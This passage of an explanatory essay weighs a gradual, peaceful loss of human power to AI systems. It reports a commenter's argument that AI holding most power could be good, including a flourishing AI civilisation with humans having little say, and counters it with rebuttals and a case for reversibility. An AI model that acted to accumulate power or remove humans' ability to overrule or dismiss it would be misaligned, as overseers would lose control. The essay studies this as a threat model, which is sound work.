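Their argument, though, is mainly about people who stop getting what they want, not people who stop wanting control. They define a social system as aligned to the degree that it gives humans what they want. By that definition, a world whose people were glad to leave everything to AI could count as well aligned. Anyone who thinks such a world would still be bad needs a further premise, such as that governing oneself is valuable whether or not people care about it.

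The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her life at will, however kindly they treat her. A slave with a gentle master, for example, is still unfree. On this view, even if the town's residents are content, they are free only if they can overrule or dismiss the AI.

A commenter on the gradual disempowerment paper argued instead that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good. Aristocrats lost influence in the industrial revolution, but they didn't necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. Similarly, people might live comfortably on their property, as retired people live on savings, while AI systems held most of the power. The commenter added that AI systems may have interests that matter morally. If so, a flourishing AI civilisation could be good in itself, even if humans had little say in it.

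Other commenters doubted that the law would go on protecting people's property. One asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitats. Another objection was that AI systems might eventually own all capital if they earned higher returns on it than people did. Another weakness of the comparison with the aristocracy is that the people who replaced the aristocrats were human too, and needed the same food, land and clean air.

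The two sides therefore disagree partly about values and partly about whether humans without power would stay safe. The town is a mild case, because human judges still hear appeals and a national parliament could remove the AI. If people everywhere gave up control, no outside authority could give it back to them. Even someone who sees nothing wrong with people willingly giving up power has a reason to want the decision to be reversible, in case the protections fail or people change their minds again.
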